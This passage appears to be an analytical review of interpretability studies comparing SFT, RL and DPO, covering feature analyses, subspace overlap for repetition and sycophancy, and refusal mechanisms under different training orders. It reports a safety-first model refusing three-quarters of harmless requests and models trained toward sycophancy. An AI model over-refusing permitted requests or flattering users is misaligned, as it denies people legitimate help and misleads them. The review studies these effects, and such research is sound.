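| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

The smaller models clearly have different math scores. The larger models' scores are 2.2 points apart, but with only 500 problems the true gap could be 5 or 6 points. Unequal math scores are still a poor explanation for the features, because the RL models improved more but changed less, and the pair with closer scores showed the same pattern.

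The difference in learning rates is a better alternative explanation, since the rate was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. The study also used the crosscoder penalty that Minder and colleagues showed can make a strengthened concept look new. SFT's high learning rate may have strengthened many existing concepts enough to cause this error.

Outside math, the larger models differ by 46 points on CommonsenseQA. Some of these differences may reflect answer format rather than knowledge. Before training, the smaller model scored 20.1%, about what guessing would give with five options per question, so RL may only have taught it to answer multiple-choice questions properly. Researchers dispute whether SFT memorizes while RL generalizes, because SFT's results also depend on the optimization settings, the data and the model's capability (*Capsule Lens*, 2026).

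The study then looked for features that cause generalization. Using questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, it found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active after RL on all five general tests. Amplifying them in the original models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and test. However, the original models started at 0% on these questions, so their scores could only rise. Switching to another option at random would correct 25% of wrong answers with five options and 33% with four. Similarly, the RL models started at 100%, so disabling features could only lower their scores. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the ones it found. It also didn't look for the same features in the SFT models, so the experiment can't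 explain why the two methods differ.

### SFT and DPO on repetition and flattery

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, concluded that SFT rewrites the internal geometry of a behavior while reward-based training mostly reuses it. Their controlled experiments compare SFT only with DPO, not with RL in which the model learns from its own new answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to either increase or decrease two behaviors, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

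For each behavior, they selected a few dozen neurons whose activity predicts it and found the main directions along which that activity varies. They then measured how far training had turned the space spanned by these directions. If θᵢ are the angles between the old and new spaces, and r is the number of dimensions, the overlap is

S = (1/r) Σ cos² θᵢ

An overlap of 1 means the space hasn't moved. The overlap averaged 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. Applying DPO after SFT gave a lower overlap than SFT alone in all four cases.

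The study reports two behavior scores for each model. If training worked, models trained to show more of a behavior should score differently from those trained to show less.

| Behavior | Method | Scores when trained for more | Scores when trained for less | Overlap with base (more, less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.968 and 0.723 | 0.920 and 0.372 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Repetition | DPO | 0.918 and 0.403 | 0.885 and 0.434 | 0.96, 0.92 |
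| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.886 and 0.646 | 0.442 and 0.330 | 0.77, 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.370 and 0.474 | 0.342 and 0.436 | 0.94, 0.94 |

The DPO models' scores differ by at most 0.04 depending on which way they were trained, compared with 0.44 for SFT. DPO may therefore have left the geometry unchanged because it hardly changed the behavior. The DPO objective also keeps the model close to its starting point, which would limit internal changes.

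The researchers could test this with their existing checkpoints by comparing the final DPO models with early SFT checkpoints that have the same behavior scores. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports that the overlap fell early in SFT, so some of the difference might remain in that comparison. Until someone makes it, the study is weak evidence about what the two methods do at equal behavior.

### Refusals trained in a different order

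A model may refuse because it doesn't know the answer or because answering would be unsafe. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models to refuse for both reasons. Every run used SFT, with the knowledge data first, the safety data first, or the two mixed. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and the unsafe half of XSTest), on harmless XSTest requests that sound harmful, and on general tests.

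| Version | AdvBench refused | Unsafe XSTest refused | Harmless XSTest refused | MMLU | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 100% | 26.4% | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 69.4% | 100% | 15.2% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 95.4% | 100% | 74.8% | 46.6% | 35.3% |
| Mixed | 70.8% | 100% | 16.0% | 55.4% | 52.3% |

Training on safety first produced the most refusals, but the model also refused three-quarters of the harmless requests and lost 30 points on math. All four versions would have counted as equal if matched only on unsafe XSTest requests. Son and colleagues chose the versions trained on knowledge first for their main analysis.

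Son and colleagues compared internals on sets of four similar prompts. For example, a set might contain requests for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a private individual, a public library and a building's management office. The models should refuse the first two requests and answer the others. Of 269 sets, the researchers kept the 213 on which all six models, three original and three retrained, behaved as intended.

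Researchers can match models' refusal rates without retraining by keeping only the prompts that all the models refuse or all answer. But a model that barely refuses a prompt counts the same as one that refuses it firmly, so the models' tendency to refuse may still differ. This selection also removes the prompts on which the models disagree, where differences between them might be easiest to find.

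In all six models, the two kinds of refusal shift activations in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the most similar layer. Probes trained to separate unsafe prompts from their harmless counterparts were 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. Son and colleagues conclude that models first commit to refusing and later specify why. A simpler explanation for the weak transfer is that the knowledge probes partly learned to detect made-up names, which the safety prompts don't contain.

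The order of training hardly affected these probes. For Llama, accuracy from safety to knowledge was 85.4% when knowledge was trained first and 84.7% when safety was trained first, although the two versions refuse harmless requests at very different rates. A probe can distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones even in a model that refuses both, so similar probe results don't show that two models refuse by the same mechanism.

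### Equal recipes or equal refusal rates

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, held the recipe fixed instead. They trained two OpenAI models with the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. One learned when to refuse. The other learned to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, with the reward

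reward = helpfulness × safety

where both factors range from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can earn a high reward. Human reviewers rated 90% of this model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Because the recipes are otherwise equal, this design can show the total effect of changing the safety training. But if someone compared the two models' internals, a weaker refusal signal in the second might only mean that it refuses less often. Retraining the second model to refuse as often as the first would defeat the purpose of the method. It would be better to match the models on their share of safe answers, which is already similar, and treat the form of those answers as part of the effect.

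A comparison based on the automatic helpfulness scores can include unequal behavior because the scores cover only answers graded safe, and training affects which answers those are. The two models' averages may therefore cover different prompts, which is the post-treatment problem again. The human comparisons avoid this problem by including both models' answers to every prompt.

A search found no study that compares refusal mechanisms across training methods at closely matched refusal rates. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests models trained with SFT, DPO and two related methods on the same 900 image questions, but it compares each one with the original model to measure how much training changed its refusals.

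A matched comparison would plausibly find internal differences. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) starts with SFT checkpoints that it describes as matched, trained from models whose pretraining ended with different text. The same DPO training on human preferences then lowered refusal by 9.1 points in the model with ordinary web text and by 6.8 points in the model with safety-related text. These results are behavioral, but they suggest that the checkpoints already differed internally before DPO.

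Two of Son and colleagues' Llama versions are almost well enough matched for such a study. The mixed version and the version trained on knowledge first learned from the same data, and their refusal rates differ by 1.4 points on AdvBench and 0.8 points on harmless XSTest requests. The true gaps could still be about 6 points, because the tests contain only 520 and 250 prompts. If two models each refuse around 15% of harmless requests, showing that their rates are within 3 points of each other would take about 2,400 independent prompts per model. The AdvBench results also need checking, because the original Llama refused only 21.4% of those requests but every unsafe request in XSTest, which is odd. The mixed version is also worse at math, so a difference in its internals could reflect that damage instead of a different way of refusing.
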